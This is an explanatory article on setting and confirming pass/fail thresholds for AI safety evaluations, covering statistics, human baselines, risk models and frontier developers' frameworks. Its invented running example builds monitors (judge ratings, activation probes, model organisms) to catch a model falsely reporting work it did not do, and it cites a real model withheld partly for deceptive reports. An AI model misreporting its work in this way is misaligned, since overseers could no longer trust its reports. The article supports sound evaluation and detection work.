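# Choosing pass/fail thresholds for AI evaluations from exploratory data and confirming them

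## What a pass/fail threshold does and why it needs confirming

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives to an AI model to measure what the model can do or how it tends to behave. The evaluation produces a score, and a threshold (or cutoff) is the score at which the verdict changes, for example from "capability ruled out" to "capability not ruled out", or from "no sign of the behaviour" to "behaviour present". AI developers, government institutes and outside testers rely on these verdicts to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions. They often have to pick the threshold from a small number of trial runs, and a threshold tends to look better on the runs used to choose it than on new ones.

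### From runs to a verdict

A run is one attempt by the model at one task, together with the log of what it wrote and did. A scoring method gives each run a number, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, a count of errors, or a second model's rating of how suspicious the run is. The tester may judge a single run ("this run contains a false report") or may first combine many runs into a score for the whole model, such as the share of attempts that succeeded.

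*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of a threshold for a whole model. A decision maker wants to know whether an AI system would enable software developers who work at a critical-infrastructure site, but have no security training, to attack the site from inside. The system crosses the threshold if it writes code that spreads through the network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. Gekker and colleagues choose this number last, after specifying the decision, the threat and the capability. In *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, an earlier article from the same company, Irregular, the decisions that may depend on such a number are a laboratory's choice to deploy a model and a regulator's choice to demand stricter access controls.

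Testers conclude that a model lacks a capability if its score falls on the less capable side of a rule-out threshold, and that it has the capability if its score falls on the more capable side of a rule-in threshold. The two thresholds can differ, and a score between them supports neither conclusion.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, contains several such verdicts. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon (its CB-1 level), but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one (CB-2). Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra reached OpenAI's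 "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that OpenAI planned to give the stronger cyber functions to a small group of testers first. Test results may soon affect training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that safety documentation should be mandatory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

A score in the worrying range does not always lead to a verdict. On Anthropic's test of AI-run influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated (so easy that strong models score alike) and the people targeted were simulated. These reasons are sensible, but they would be most convincing if the tester had written them down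 before seeing the score.

### Two kinds of error

A marker is one measured signal of a capability or behaviour. Each marker has its own cutoff and flags a run when its value crosses that cutoff. It can wrongly flag a run that doesn't show the capability or behaviour, or miss one that does.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| Marker flags the run | Correct detection | False alarm |
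| Marker does not flag the run | Miss | Correct clearance |

The false-alarm rate is the share of runs the marker flags among those without the behaviour. The miss rate is the share it doesn't flag among those with the behaviour. The same table applies to verdicts on whole models, with models in place of runs.

A stricter cutoff lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate, so a low rate for one error means little without the other. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives an extreme example, involving AI judges that check solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition. The study set each method's cutoff on 100 correct solutions, aiming to reject no more than 5% of correct work. One method counts how many of 16 votes go against a solution. Its cutoff came out at "more than 16 votes", which is impossible, so on the test data it rejected none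 of the 50 correct solutions and none of the 58 faulty ones. Another method, which takes votes on specific proposed errors, rejected 2 of the 50 correct solutions and 45 of the 58 faulty ones.

In a safety test, a miss and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful. Gekker and colleagues point out that missing a dangerous capability can lead to very risky decisions, while a test that is too strict holds back useful models and may make the evaluation less credible. A miss is also harder to correct, because people usually investigate an alarm but not a clean result. Developers may therefore accept extra false alarms. Anthropic did this with the classifiers that screen Fable 5.1's exchanges for cyber misuse, choosing a wider safety margin even though it knew the classifiers would block some harmless requests.

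### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A tester wants to detect runs in which a model misreports its own work, such as by saying it fixed a bug it never touched.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how the model tells users what work it has done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave this reason in a CNN report, Egypt Independent's *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the company also saw high levels of deception. Jain spoke of a "bar" but gave no score or cutoff in the statement to CNN.

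The tester in the example has five candidate markers. For each of them, a higher value is more suspicious.

| Marker | What the tester measures in each run |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Share of statements in the model's final report that the log does not bear out |
| Phantom tests | Number of software tests that the model reports as passed but never ran |
| Judge rating | Suspicion score from 0 to 100 that a second model gives after reading the report |
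| Probe score | Output of a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations |
| Changed story | Number of details that change when the tester asks the model about its work again |

The tester has 20 runs that show the behaviour and 20 control runs that do not. The target is a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, or one control run in 20, because a human reviewer must check every flagged run and reviewers have limited time. Among the rules that meet this target, the tester wants the one with the fewest misses. A team more concerned about misses could instead set a limit on the miss rate first and hire more reviewers.

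All of this requires the tester to know which runs contain a false account. Human reviewers can compare each report with the log line by line, but this is slow, which is why testers want markers, and it doesn't work where the log is incomplete. The tester can also produce the behaviour by training a copy of the model to misreport its work. Researchers call such a copy a model organism, after the laboratory animals used in biology. In the example, the 20 runs with the behaviour come from a copy trained to misreport, the 20 control runs come from a copy without that training, and reviewers have checked all 40 against the logs.

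The check matters because a model's training doesn't settle how each run should be labeled. A copy trained to misreport may still give an honest account of an easy task. Mislabeled control runs also distort the result. If reviewers overlook a false account in one of the 20 control runs, a marker that correctly flags it is counted as raising a false alarm, and that one mistake uses up the whole 5% allowance. The tester also learns less from 20 runs of one trained copy than from runs of 20 separately trained copies, because runs of the same copy share its quirks.

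Reviewers cannot check whether false accounts produced by special training resemble those that arise without it. If they differ, a marker may do well on the specially trained models by detecting traces of the training, such as a habitual phrase, and then fail on an ordinary model.

### Why the data that suggested a rule cannot also test it

Exploratory data are data that a tester may inspect freely to choose markers, cutoffs and analyses. The tester uses held-out data only to test the rule after fixing it. All 40 runs in the example are exploratory.

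Suppose the tester sorts the 20 control runs by judge rating and puts the cutoff between the highest and second-highest ratings. One control run in 20 is then above the cutoff, so the false-alarm rate is 5%, exactly on target. But the tester chose the cutoff to produce that rate and would have got 5% even if the ratings had been random, so the 5% is no evidence about the marker.

Choosing among five markers makes the problem worse. The marker with the fewest misses in 20 runs may well be the best of the five, but its low count is probably also partly due to luck, which will not carry over to new runs. The amount by which a rule looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data is called optimism, and it can be considerable in samples of this size.

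Testers need exploration to find markers, but it is a mistake to present its results as a test. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) studies software that suppresses false alarms in intensive care units. The researchers used a method to choose which set of candidate rules to search, and they note that making this choice on the same sample used to compute their error guarantee would not be legitimate. So they kept separate data for selecting a rule, certifying it and evaluating it, and checked the separation by shuffling the labels. Shuffling the selection labels changed the choice in 7 of 15 runs of the procedure, while shuffling the certification or evaluation labels changed it in none. The check is easy, and any tester could copy it. But it does not cover the researchers' own decisions, and they had adopted the selection method after seeing an earlier one perform poorly.

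Official guidance for AI testers makes the same distinction. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, recommends splitting an evaluation's items into three non-overlapping sets. Testers try things out by hand on perhaps 2 to 5 items, tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and report results on the remaining 20–30%, which they don't look at during tuning. The first two sets are exploratory data and the last is held-out data. According to the document, tuning on the items used for the final result is among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. The guidance covers tests of capability and not tests of how a model tends to behave, such as the one in the invented example, but the same reasoning applies to both.

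Splitting the items does not help if the threshold changes after the results are known. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares language models' answers with Australian clinical policy, set its pass mark at 90% in a plan written before any model was run, then raised it to 95% after a version of the results was known. The paper gives the date of the change and describes the new figure as a judgement, so readers can at least apply both marks.

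### P-value, confidence bound and power

Three statistical ideas recur whenever a tester confirms a threshold.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a stated null hypothesis is true. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a marker carries no information and flags 5% of all runs, with or without the behaviour. The tester applies the marker to 20 fresh runs with the behaviour, and it flags 4. Under the null hypothesis, it would flag 4 or more of the 20 about 1.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.016. Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value differs from the probability that the marker carries no information, which also depends on how plausible the marker was to begin with. The p-value is valid only if the tester chose the cutoff using other data. If the tester had moved the cutoff until four of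 these runs lay above it, the marker would have flagged four runs whether or not it carried any information.

A confidence bound is a limit on the true rate behind an observed one. Say the frozen rule flags none of 20 fresh control runs. The observed false-alarm rate is zero, but a rule with a true rate of *p* would leave 20 independent control runs unflagged with probability

(1 − *p*)^20,

and this falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 13.9%. The 95% upper bound is therefore 13.9%, and the tester cannot yet claim a rate below 5%. "95%" describes the method: in at least 95% of repetitions, a bound calculated this way will lie at or above the true rate.

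More data lower the bound. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) gives an example from outside AI testing. The researchers chose a threshold using 140 simulated cases with nothing to find, then applied it to 500 new cases of the same kind. None triggered it, so the upper bound on the false-alarm rate was about 1.05% at the stricter confidence level of 99.5%.

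Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Suppose the tester calls a marker informative if it flags at least 4 of 20 fresh runs with the behaviour, the minimum for a p-value below 0.05 in the case above. A marker that truly catches 30% of false accounts will pass this test about 89% of the time. One that truly catches 15%, three times the rate of a worthless marker, will pass only about 35% of the time, so the tester learns little when it fails.

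Low power is especially risky in a safety test, where people can easily mistake a failure to find a problem for evidence that there is none. The International Network advises testers to calculate the power in advance and choose the number of items accordingly, within their budget. *AusClinBench* accounts for low power in its verdicts by comparing the pass mark with a whole confidence interval, the range of true scores that the data leave plausible. The model fails if the entire interval lies below the mark and passes if the entire interval lies above it. If the interval includes the mark, *AusClinBench* labels the result "underpowered".

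### The procedure in outline

A frozen rule consists of the marker, the scoring method, the cutoff and the test, all fixed before anyone sees the held-out data. For example, *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a study of methods for telling whether two AI services run related models, fitted a cutoff of 0.725 on development data and recorded a cryptographic hash of the calibration file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. It then applied the cutoff to the held-out data without re-estimating it. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers what to publish afterwards: how the testers separated pilot, tuning and held-out data, what rules governed revisions after the split, and how they will protect the held-out items from later use.

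In order, the tester's steps are:

1. Propose: state the decision, the behaviour or capability in question, the candidate markers and the error rates that the decision can bear.
2. Fit: choose a marker, a scoring method and a cutoff on the exploratory data.
3. Freeze: record the rule and the test it must pass, with a date, before seeing any held-out data.
4. Confirm: apply the frozen rule to the held-out data and calculate the p-value or confidence bound.
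5. Report: publish the result whichever way it came out, along with the rules that were tried and any departure from the plan.

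## Where a proposed threshold comes from

A tester has to propose a threshold before there are many runs to fit it to. The first number usually comes from human experts' scores, expert judgement of what a task requires, a model that works back from harm, or earlier AI models' scores. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives real values for most of these. Its thresholds relate to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the company's tiers of safeguards. For weapons, the ASL-3 capability level is significant help to people with basic technical training, and ASL-4 is substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. The company treats a single test's threshold as a reference point and doesn't base a verdict on it alone.

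### Human baselines

The simplest procedure is to give human experts the test and use their average score as the threshold. Anthropic does this with a multiple-choice virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The questions combine text and images, and a test-taker must select all the correct statements and no incorrect ones. Experts averaged 22.1%, so Anthropic set the threshold there. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%.

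The experts' average is itself an estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten experts average 22% on a test and that their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one group of ten to another, is

10 / √10 ≈ 3.2 points,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 29%. A model that scores 25% has beaten these ten people, but not necessarily experts in general. The model's score is uncertain too. On 100 questions, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 4.3 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap between model and experts has a standard error of √(3.2² + 4.3²) ≈ 5.4 points, so a lead of 3 points means very little. Errors of this size wouldn't matter for Opus 4.6, which scored more than twice the baseline, but they would for a model close to it.

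Recruiting more experts narrows the interval but doesn't correct an unfair comparison. The threshold will be too low if the experts are tired, work outside their specialty or lack the search tools that the model has. Their score also depends on which questions they answer. In a preliminary trial by SecureBio, biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of a creative-biology question set. If that subset is harder than the rest, 14% understates what they would score on the whole set.

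Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% on the creative-biology questions, above the human baseline of 14%, but Anthropic doesn't treat that baseline as a pass/fail threshold. It expects that a model with a poor score couldn't help design novel biological weapons, but finds it unclear what score would show that one could. A human baseline shows how a model compares with people on a test, but even with more data it can't show whether matching them is dangerous.

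A single expert solution is an even weaker baseline, because it doesn't show how much experts differ. In one of Anthropic's forecasting tasks, where a lower error is better, the human baseline was 5.8 and the best attempt by Opus 4.6 reached 5.76, so the model crossed the threshold by less than 1% in one trial. Another expert, or the same expert on another day, could easily have scored below 5.76.

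Testers can avoid some of these problems by collecting the baseline at the same time as the result. In a creative-biology trial, Anthropic divided 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology into a group with access to the model and a control group with only the internet. The threshold, set in advance, required a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

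When a threshold is set on the ratio of a treatment group's score to a control group's, error in the control group's score adds to the error in the ratio. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that in Anthropic's expert trials the ratio of assisted to unassisted scores rose from 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below a pre-registered threshold of 2. They also note that these ratios came from small samples and had no confidence intervals. If each group's average had a standard error of 10%, the ratio's standard error would be about 14%, and an observed 1.97 would be compatible with true values from roughly 1.5 to 2.6, so it couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold.

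### Expert judgement of what a task requires

Where no human score exists or would mean much, experts can state what a model would have to achieve for the result to matter. In two of Anthropic's tests, the model must complete the steps for acquiring a virus, from designing the workflow to writing laboratory protocols. A score below 50% rules out the ASL-3 capability, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and a score in between means more evaluation is needed. Anthropic does not derive these round numbers. They presumably reflect a judgement that an attacker could use a nearly complete process but not a half-complete one.

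Outside specialists can supply the judgement instead. Anthropic's partners helped set a lower and an upper bound for each of six computational biology tasks developed with the company Faculty.ai. The lower bounds are the rule-out thresholds, and Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass all six. Experts who are unsure where the concern begins can show this by setting the two bounds further apart.

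Experts can also convert a score into working time. In a task on speeding up low-level machine-learning code, Anthropic estimates that a fourfold speedup takes a human expert about 1 hour, a 200-fold speedup about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. The threshold is 100-fold. The conversion makes an unfamiliar unit meaningful, but the hours do not rise in proportion to the speedup. Going from 4-fold to 200-fold takes about 7 hours, and going from there to 300-fold takes about 32 more. A modest error in the speedup near the top of the scale therefore becomes a large error in hours.

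Sometimes the threshold follows almost directly from how experts define the capability. Anthropic's checkpoint for autonomy includes reliably completing most software tasks that take an entry-level engineer 2 to 8 hours, so the cutoff is a pass rate of 50%. Anthropic applies this cutoff to 45 bug fixes that people estimated would take more than an hour. Some of these are probably easier than the tasks in the definition, which makes a score below the cutoff stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of the 45 on average, just below the 22.5 needed.

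Other experts might have chosen a different threshold, which is the weakness of relying on expert judgement. Anthropic calls the threshold on its second AI research suite subjective. The suite's overall score combines scores on several tasks, weighted by each task's quality and how well it covers important research skills, and Anthropic set a deliberately conservative cutoff of 0.6. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, so slightly different weights could have put either model below the cutoff.

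People may also answer a different question from the one the tester asked. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it already could. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered positively. Each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the final count was 0 of 16. The clarification was reasonable, but Anthropic mentions no similar follow-up with the other eleven, and checking only the positive answers can only lower the count.

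OpenAI relies heavily on expert judgement and publishes few numerical cutoffs, so its thresholds are mostly descriptions of capabilities. The High level for cybersecurity, for instance, covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at a High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at a Critical level it requires safeguards during development too. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from OpenAI, says that automated tests indicate whether a model has reached these levels, and that experts use "deep dives" to check that the tests measure the right things. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests.

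In practice, judgement has settled the difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card treats the model as High in biology as a precaution, while stating that the company has no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Relying on judgement lets the company act before the evidence is complete, but outsiders cannot easily work out what result would have led to the opposite verdict.

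### Working back from harm

A risk model starts with the amount of harm that someone is willing to accept and works back to the capability that would cause it. Anterola and colleagues use the standard form. For each way of causing harm, the expected harm in a year is

*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between *E* with AI and *E* without it, added up over all the ways of causing harm.

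To get a threshold, the tester sets this difference equal to the largest acceptable increase and solves for *P*. In an invented case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain fraud, each success costs $1 million, and 2% of attempts succeed without AI. If society will accept at most $5 million a year of extra harm, and AI changes only the success rate, then *P* may rise by

5 million / (1,000 × 1 million) = 0.5 percentage points,

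to 2.5%. The tester must then find the test score at which a model would raise real success rates to 2.5%. This last step is usually the weakest, because very few data connect test scores to what happens outside the test.

Anterola and colleagues apply the method in a July 2026 proposal for harmonised thresholds, meaning a minimum standard and a shared way of measuring it for all developers, who could still set stricter limits. For cybercrime, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year and divide it among ten types of attack. They then estimate how AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, would change the number of attempted attacks and how often they succeed. With unrestricted public access, they estimate the extra harm at $67.9 billion a year. To bring this below $1 billion, a figure taken from a California AI safety law, a developer would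 have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

The 1.5% figure is much less certain than it looks. The confidence interval for worldwide damage runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The extra harm scales with that damage, so this uncertainty alone means the permitted access could be anywhere from about 7.4% to 0.74%. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves and call them illustrative. They also acknowledge that the California figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Their conclusion that public access exceeds the $1 billion mark is firmer, because it holds across the damage estimate's whole range.

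The method doesn't yet produce a number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that nobody can observe *N*, *P* or *h*, or check experts' estimates against outcomes. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a future threshold should look like but decline to set one.

Developers rarely state the acceptable level of harm from which a threshold would be derived. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the 12 expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Eight scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful.

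A developer can reason back from harm without numbers. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. This ties the threshold to a specific danger, but Google still needs one of the other sources to turn the level into a test score.

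### Scores of earlier and reference models

A tester can also set the threshold relative to models whose abilities people already know. Anthropic did this when it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It chose this threshold to avoid difficult and subjective judgements about whether a model had reached a higher capability level.

The minimum cyber threshold in the harmonised proposal is also based on how earlier models performed, and Anterola and colleagues state that it doesn't depend on their harm calculation. It uses a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The proposal sets the threshold there because no model before 2026 completed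 the attack. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, did. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

The record of earlier models is less clear than the line suggests. Opus 4.6 completed none of 10 attempts, and Anterola and colleagues list its success rate as below 5%. But by the calculation used earlier for false alarms, 10 failures alone are consistent with a true rate of up to about 26%. They also require the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to exceed zero, so that one lucky attempt can't decide the result. This adds no protection, because a single success in 10 attempts already gives a lower bound of about 0.25%. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one completion", which is easier to meet with more attempts. A model with a true rate of 1% would trigger it about 10% of the time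 in 10 attempts and 63% of the time in 100. The proposal requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, but a common standard needs all testers to use the same number.

For AI systems that speed up AI research, the threshold is set relative to a past trend. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold at which a model causes AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They derive it from OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. OpenAI's threshold involves five times the 2024 pace for "several months", which they take to mean three, while Anthropic's involves twice the usual pace for a year. Both yield 12 extra months of progress at the baseline pace, since the first adds four months of progress per month for 3 months and the second adds one per month for 12.

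Anterola and colleagues test the rule on Mythos Preview with a combined index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's frontier models gained 16 points in the 134 days from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, taken from Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is about 16.4 points a year, so recent progress was about 2.7 times as fast. The baseline uses only two models, and the recent scores were taken somewhat imprecisely from a published document. Even if all four scores were off by a point in the least favourable direction, the ratio would be about 3.4, and the model would remain below the threshold.

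Results from reference models are a poor basis for a threshold when the test conditions change. Anthropic ran a trial of how well experts write a virology protocol with a model's help. Participants had 2 days with Opus 4, 3 days with Opus 4.6 and 4 days with Opus 4.5, and their protocols averaged 8.4, 6.6 and 5.6 critical failures, respectively. Failures fell as the time allowed rose, so these averages don't show that Opus 4.6 is less helpful than Opus 4.5.

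Comparing each new model with the previous one can also hide a large total change, because no single step looks alarming if each model is only slightly better than the last. Anthropic calls this a "frog-boiling effect" and gives it as a reason not to use its creative-biology scores as strong evidence for ruling out ASL-4. Comparing every release with the same reference, such as Opus 4.5 or the 2024 trend, avoids this problem.

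### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

A model can improve between assessments, so a warning that comes only at the level of concern may come too late. Google therefore sets alert thresholds below its levels of concern, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. An alert means that a model may reach one of these levels before the next full assessment. The distance between the alert threshold and the Critical Capability Level is the safety buffer. Google may base an alert on test results, expert assessments and other information.

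The size of the buffer follows from three quantities. If *C* is the score at the level of concern, *g* the fastest plausible gain per month, *t* the months until the next assessment and *m* a margin for measurement error, the alert should be no higher than

*C* − *g* × *t* − *m*.

If *C* is 60, *g* is 3 points a month, *t* is 4 months and *m* is 5 points (all invented values), the alert threshold should be 43. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the tester must either lower the threshold to 31 or keep it at 43 and test every two months. Google also names more frequent tests and adjusted alert thresholds as remedies for when progress makes the buffer inadequate.

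An alert prompts Google to assess how close the model is to the level of concern and to prepare a response. It does not establish that the model is dangerous. A wider buffer produces more alerts for models that turn out to be acceptable, and the company has to pay for those investigations. The buffer also protects only against progress that the tester thought plausible, so a sudden jump larger than *g* × *t* + *m* can carry a model past both lines at once.

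### Best-of-several scoring

A threshold has meaning only together with the rule that turns attempts into a score. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of independent attempts. It fails five times in a row with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so it solves the task at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time. The model therefore falls below a 50% threshold if the score is the success rate per attempt, but above it if the score is the chance of at least one success in five attempts.

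| Success per attempt | At least once in five | All five times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

The conversion works for one task with independent attempts, but not for the average over a test. A model that averages 30% could have a 30% chance of solving each task. It would then solve about 83% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. But it could also always solve 30% of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case extra attempts wouldn't help. A tester therefore needs the results for each task to convert a threshold from one scoring rule to another.

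Best-of-several scoring also raises scores that aren't simply pass or fail. In the virology tasks with thresholds of 50% and 80%, Anthropic reports the highest score from five attempts. For Opus 4.6, this was 0.79 on an influenza task and 0.9 on a coronavirus task. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A mean of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would therefore produce a best score of about 0.8. For these tests, Anthropic also takes the highest result across several versions of the model from different stages of training, which raises the reported score further.

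Whether to score a model by its best attempt or by its success rate per attempt depends on the danger. The best attempt is the relevant measure if an attacker can try many times and recognise a success, because one success is enough. The success rate matters more if a failed attempt would expose the attacker or waste scarce material. Using the best attempt is cautious when the tester wants to rule a capability out, but it makes a threshold for ruling one in easier to reach. It also makes the comparison with people unfair if the baseline is an average expert with one attempt.

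The software around the model is also part of the scoring rule. On the code-speedup task, Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard setup and 427-fold with an experimental one. By Anthropic's conversion into working time, the first result corresponds to just under 8 hours of expert work and the second to more than 40.

### Starting cutoffs for the invented example

The tester who wants to detect false accounts of a model's work can draw on the same sources. All the values below are invented.

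| Marker | Source | Proposed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Reports by human engineers on the same tasks | More than 12% of statements, which 2 of 40 engineers' reports exceeded |
| Phantom tests | Expert judgement | 1 or more |
| Judge rating | Costs of a miss and a review | The rating at which a false account is 5% likely |
| Probe score | Runs of an earlier model that reviewers found honest | The highest score among those runs |
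| Changed story | Expert judgement | 3 or more details |

The engineers' average would be a bad cutoff for unsupported claims, because roughly half of their honest reports might exceed it. The tester wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, so the tester uses the level that only 5% of the reports exceeded. With 40 reports, this level depends on two or three unusual ones, so it is even less certain than an average.

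The tester sets the cutoff for the judge rating by comparing the time a review takes with the time a missed false account wastes. If these are one hour and 20 hours, a review is worthwhile whenever the probability of a false account exceeds 1/20, or 5%. The 40 exploratory runs can help the tester find which rating corresponds to that probability. But half of those runs contain false accounts, probably a much larger share than in ordinary use, so the tester must correct for the difference.

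Changing the scoring rule after choosing a cutoff can change the false-alarm rate. Suppose a cutoff for the judge rating gives a false-alarm rate of 5% when the judge reads each report once. If the tester later has the judge read each report five times and keeps the highest rating, the rate could rise to 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, assuming the five ratings are independent. The tester should therefore decide how many times the judge reads each report before choosing the cutoff.

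## Fitting a cutoff to a small sample

The tester in the invented example now has five markers with provisional cutoffs, and 40 labelled runs for improving those cutoffs. To fit a cutoff, the tester tries every possible value on these runs, counts the errors at each one, and chooses a value by a stated rule. With only 20 runs of each kind, a good part of the chosen cutoff's apparent success is due to luck, and the tester can estimate how much.

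### Sweeping the cutoff

The tester sorts the 40 runs by score, starts with a cutoff above the highest score so that the marker flags nothing, and then lowers the cutoff past one run at a time. Each newly flagged run with a false account raises the hit rate (the share of such runs that the marker flags, or 1 minus the miss rate) by 1/20, and each newly flagged control run raises the false-alarm rate by 1/20. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cutoff produces a staircase called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the marker flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A worthless marker's curve stays near the diagonal between these corners, while a good marker's curve climbs steeply before it moves right.

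A judge model that answers only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" gives a single point instead of a curve of detections against false alarms. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking the judge for a grade on a fixed scale and applying the cutoff to the grade, which works even if the tester can't see inside the model. Grades also allow a fair comparison between judges. Two judges at their default settings are at arbitrary points on different curves, so the one with fewer false alarms may simply have a stricter cutoff for flagging.

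### Rules for choosing a point on the curve

Write *H*(*c*) for the hit rate at cutoff *c* and *F*(*c*) for the false-alarm rate. The most common rule is to choose the cutoff with the highest Youden index,

*J*(*c*) = *H*(*c*) − *F*(*c*),

which is the height of the curve above the diagonal. It is 0 for a worthless marker and 1 for a perfect one. The index treats a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate as exactly as bad as a one-point rise in the miss rate. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which tests a detector of machine-written text, notes that the resulting cutoff doesn't depend on any target for false alarms, so a tester with a target can't use the index to meet it.

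A cost-weighted rule takes account of how harmful each error is and how common the behaviour is. If *π* is the share of runs with the behaviour in ordinary use, *C*_F the cost of a false alarm and *C*_M the cost of a miss, the tester chooses the cutoff with the lowest expected cost per run:

*L*(*c*) = *C*_F × (1 − *π*) × *F*(*c*) + *C*_M × *π* × (1 − *H*(*c*)).

In the example, a review takes one hour and a missed false account wastes 20 hours. A miss also saves the hour of review, so *C*_F is 1 and *C*_M is 19. The table applies both rules to invented judge ratings. Each cutoff in the first six rows is the rating of a control run.

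| Flag ratings above | Controls flagged (of 20) | False accounts flagged (of 20) | Youden index | Cost in hours if *π* = 1% | Cost if *π* = 5% | Cost if *π* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 5.70 |
| 80 | 1 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 4.30 |
| 70 | 2 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.90 |
| 60 | 4 | 17 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.53 |
| 50 | 7 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
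| 40 | 11 | 19 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| (every run) | 20 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The Youden index is highest at 60, where the marker flags 4 of the 20 controls, four times the tester's limit. The cutoff with the lowest cost depends on *π*, the share of ordinary runs that contain a false account. If *π* is 1%, that cutoff is 85. If *π* is 5%, it is 60, because the two errors then have equal weight and minimizing the cost is the same as maximizing the Youden index. A tester who used the 50% share in the exploratory data as *π* would wrongly conclude that reviewing every run is best. Testers seldom know *π* well, so they should calculate the cost for a range of values and see whether the choice of cutoff changes.

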